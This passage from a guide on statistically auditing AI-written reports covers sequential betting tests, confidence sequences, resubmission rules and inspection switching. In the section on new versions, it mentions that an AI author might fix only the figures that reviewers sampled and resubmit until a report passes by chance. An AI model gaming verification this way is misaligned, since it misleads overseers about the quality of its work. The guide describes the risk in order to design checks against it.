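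Reviewers can always safely stop early to fail a report. If the rule allows at most one error in 300 checks, they can stop at the second error, even if it comes at check 40. But they shouldn't then use the two errors in 40 checks to estimate a 5% error rate for the report, because they stopped when an error appeared.

### A test that lets reviewers stop at any time

A different kind of test lets reviewers look at the results after every check. Ramdas and colleagues explain it as a bet. A skeptic starts with $1 and bets against a claim at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If the skeptic becomes rich, the claim is probably false.

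Suppose the claim is that at least 3% of the figures are wrong, and the reviewers bet that only 1% are. Each check multiplies their money by the probability of the result if 1% are wrong, divided by its probability if 3% are:

- correct figure: 0.99/0.97, or about 1.021
- wrong figure: 0.01/0.03, or 1/3

If exactly 3% of the figures are wrong, the average multiplier is

0.97 × (0.99/0.97) + 0.03 × (1/3) = 0.99 + 0.01 = 1

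so the reviewers can't expect to gain anything. With a higher error rate, they lose money on average. A gambler who starts with $1 in a fair game and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, a result known as Ville's inequality. Reviewers who reach 20 can therefore reject the claim with 95% confidence, however often they looked.

| Errors found | Checks fixed in advance | Checks in the betting test |
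|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 147 |
| 1 | 157 | 202 |
| 2 | 208 | 257 |

Without errors, the test takes 147 checks, since 1.0206^147 is just over 20. For each error, reviewers need about 54 more correct figures to triple the money again. A fixed sample is smaller in every row, but reviewers have to choose the row before they start. The rules of the betting test allow them to continue after an error.

For the running example's limit of 2%, the reviewers could bet on an error rate of 0.5%. They would then accept the report after 198 checks with no errors, or after 290 checks with one error. Both totals are within their 300 checks, and finding no errors would save them about 100.

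The reviewers must choose the bet before they see any results. In a simulation in *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026), a tester watched up to 500 coin tosses and stopped as soon as the evidence reached 20. The tester wrongly rejected a fair coin 4.2% of the time with a bet fixed in advance, and 22.5% of the time when refitting the bet to the tosses already seen.

Some acceptable reports will never pass. In the test of the 3% claim, the money shrinks in the long run if more than about 1.8% of the figures are wrong. If 2.5% are wrong, the report is under the 3% limit, but the money will probably never reach 20. Reviewers should therefore set a maximum number of checks. If they reach that maximum before the money reaches 20, they haven't shown that the report is acceptable.

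The test also counts only errors that reviewers recognize. If they recognize 60% of the wrong figures they check, rejecting the 3% claim shows only that less than 5% of the figures are wrong.

#### Confidence sequences

Reviewers can bet against every possible error rate at once, starting with a separate $1 for each. After each check, they rule out any rate for which the $1 has grown to at least $20. The remaining rates form a range, and the ranges from successive checks are called a *confidence sequence*. With 95% confidence, the true error rate lies in all of them, so reviewers may stop at any point and report the current range. An ordinary 95% range is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance.

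Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, developed a version for finite lists. The user gives each possible number of wrong figures a starting weight, and the weights add up to 1. After each check, Bayes' rule updates them. The range contains every number k for which

starting weight of k / current weight of k < 20

so a number drops out when its weight has fallen to a twentieth of what it was. In an example with 650 green and 350 red balls in an urn, the ranges for the two colors stopped overlapping after 61 draws, which showed that most of the balls were green.

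Poor starting weights can widen the range but can't make it invalid. If the reviewers start with equal weights for all possible numbers of wrong figures, 300 clean checks give an upper bound of 2.8% on the error rate. Starting weights that put the average error rate at about 1% can reduce this bound to 1.4%. A sample of 300 fixed in advance gives a bound of 1%, which is lower because the reviewers can't choose when to stop.

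Choosing carefully which records to check can reduce the number of checks needed. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) studied 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, which affect conservation payments. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas' method typically needed 4,021 checks to estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points. The method developed by Lin, Krever and colleagues needed 603, partly because it predicted where the labels were most uncertain and checked more of those records. A margin of two percentage points is too wide to show whether the error rate is below a 2% limit, but a similar method could do so with more checks.

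Lin and colleagues also show why the error rate alone isn't enough to judge how errors affect a result. The original labels gave a diversity score of 8.16, which fell to 4.94 after experts corrected them. Mistaking cattle for a lion affects the score because it adds a rare species, but confusing two common species may hardly change it. After correcting the errors in a report, reviewers should recalculate any conclusion that depends on the corrected figures.

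### When the AI writes a new version

An AI system can rewrite a failed report in minutes and resubmit it, so a report can eventually pass by chance without improving. If every version has 200 wrong figures and a 5% chance of passing, there is a 51% chance that at least one of 14 versions will pass.

Each new version needs a new random sample, because the author knows which figures the reviewers checked last time and may have corrected only those. The AI may also have changed figures that were right before, so a program should compare the two versions. If the comparison shows that only the three known errors have changed, the report still fails, and there is nothing new to test.

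The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963) allowed a supplier to resubmit a rejected batch of goods only after re-examining every item and removing or correcting the defective ones. For a report with 10,000 figures, reviewers can instead require the author to explain what caused the error, repair every figure it affected and rerun the automated tests. The US military specification *MIL-DTL-642E* requires stricter inspection of resubmitted batches and disclosure of the earlier rejection by the supplier.

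The statistics should also account for earlier versions that failed. One way is to accept a 2.5% risk of passing a bad first version, 1.25% for the second, and so on, halving the risk each time. The total chance that a bad version passes then stays below 5%, however many the author submits. For the 2% limit, the first version needs 181 clean checks, the second 215 and the third 249.

In the betting test, reviewers can carry losses over from one version to the next. If they find six errors in 300 checks of the first version, their money falls to about $0.55. They start the second version with that amount and need 176 clean checks instead of 147 to reach $20. They should never carry over gains, because a good first version could then help a bad second one pass.

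### Tightening and relaxing checks over time

An organization that gets a report from the same AI system every week can learn from its record. A later edition of the factory standard, the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), has rules for this and lists data and records among the things inspectors can apply it to:

| Current checks | Change to | When |
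|---|---|---|
| Normal | Tightened | Two of the last five or fewer batches failed |
| Tightened | Normal | Five batches in a row passed |
| Tightened | No more sampling until the producer acts | Five batches failed under tightened checks |
| Normal | Reduced | Ten batches in a row passed with few defects, and production is steady |
| Reduced | Normal | One batch failed, or production became irregular |

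Resubmitted batches don't count under these rules, so a producer can't improve its record by submitting the same batch again. *MIL-STD-1916*, another military standard, also requires the producer to correct the cause of the defects before inspectors may return from tightened to normal checks.

These rules work well only if good reports nearly always pass. If a report can have at most one error in 300 checks, one with 0.5% of its figures wrong will fail about 44% of the time. A system producing such reports would have a 73% chance of failing at least two out of five, which would trigger tightened checks. Using about 590 checks and allowing up to six errors would pass its reports about 97% of the time, while still failing a report at the 2% limit 95% of the time. Those checks would take about 30 hours if good provenance records cut each one to three minutes.

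Inspectors sometimes skip whole batches. US agricultural rules in eCFR's *§ 42.120 Description and qualification* allow this only if all batches are expected to be of essentially the same quality. Inspectors must also choose at random which batches to skip, and CustomsMobile's *Flow diagram for skip lot sampling and inspection* rules out picking every other one.

#### After a model update

A good record is weak evidence about a system that has since changed. ISO's current standard, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), is for batches from one producer using one production process, and inspectors have to treat each process separately. A new AI model is arguably a new process, even if the product keeps its name, and so is a major change to the prompt, the scripts or the data sources.

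Suppose the reviewers have seen ten good reports and so decide to check only 60 figures and allow one error. An update then raises the error rate from 0.5% to 3%. The first bad report has a 46% chance of passing. With 300 checks and one error allowed, the chance would have been about 0.1%.

Reviewers should return to normal checks after every significant change and start a new record. They need to know when changes happen, so the provenance records should include the model's exact version. If the provider can change the model without telling anyone, reduced checks are hard to justify.

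### How to report the result

"Experts verified this report" tells readers almost nothing. AICPA suggests that auditors document the population and how they made sure it was complete, the definition of an error, the reasons for the limit and the accepted risk, how they chose the sample, and what they found and concluded. For the running example, with invented details, a statement could read:

> We listed all 10,000 figures in version 1 of this report, including those in tables and charts, and a separate program found none missing from the list. After the text was final, we rolled dice to draw 300 figures, each with the same chance of selection, and compared them with their original sources. We counted a figure as wrong if it didn't match its source after rounding, if the sentence misdescribed it, or if we couldn't trace it. One was wrong: a growth rate from the wrong year. We corrected it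 and checked the other 45 figures from the same table, which were right. We estimate that about 33 figures in the original report were wrong, and we are 95% confident that no more than 155 (1.6%) were, which is below the limit of 200 we set before we started. This bound assumes that we recognized every error in the sample. In a test with 30 planted errors, we found 27; if we caught real errors at the same rate, the bound would be about 172. We tested no earlier version. We did not check whether the report leaves out anything important, and any figure we didn't check may still be wrong.
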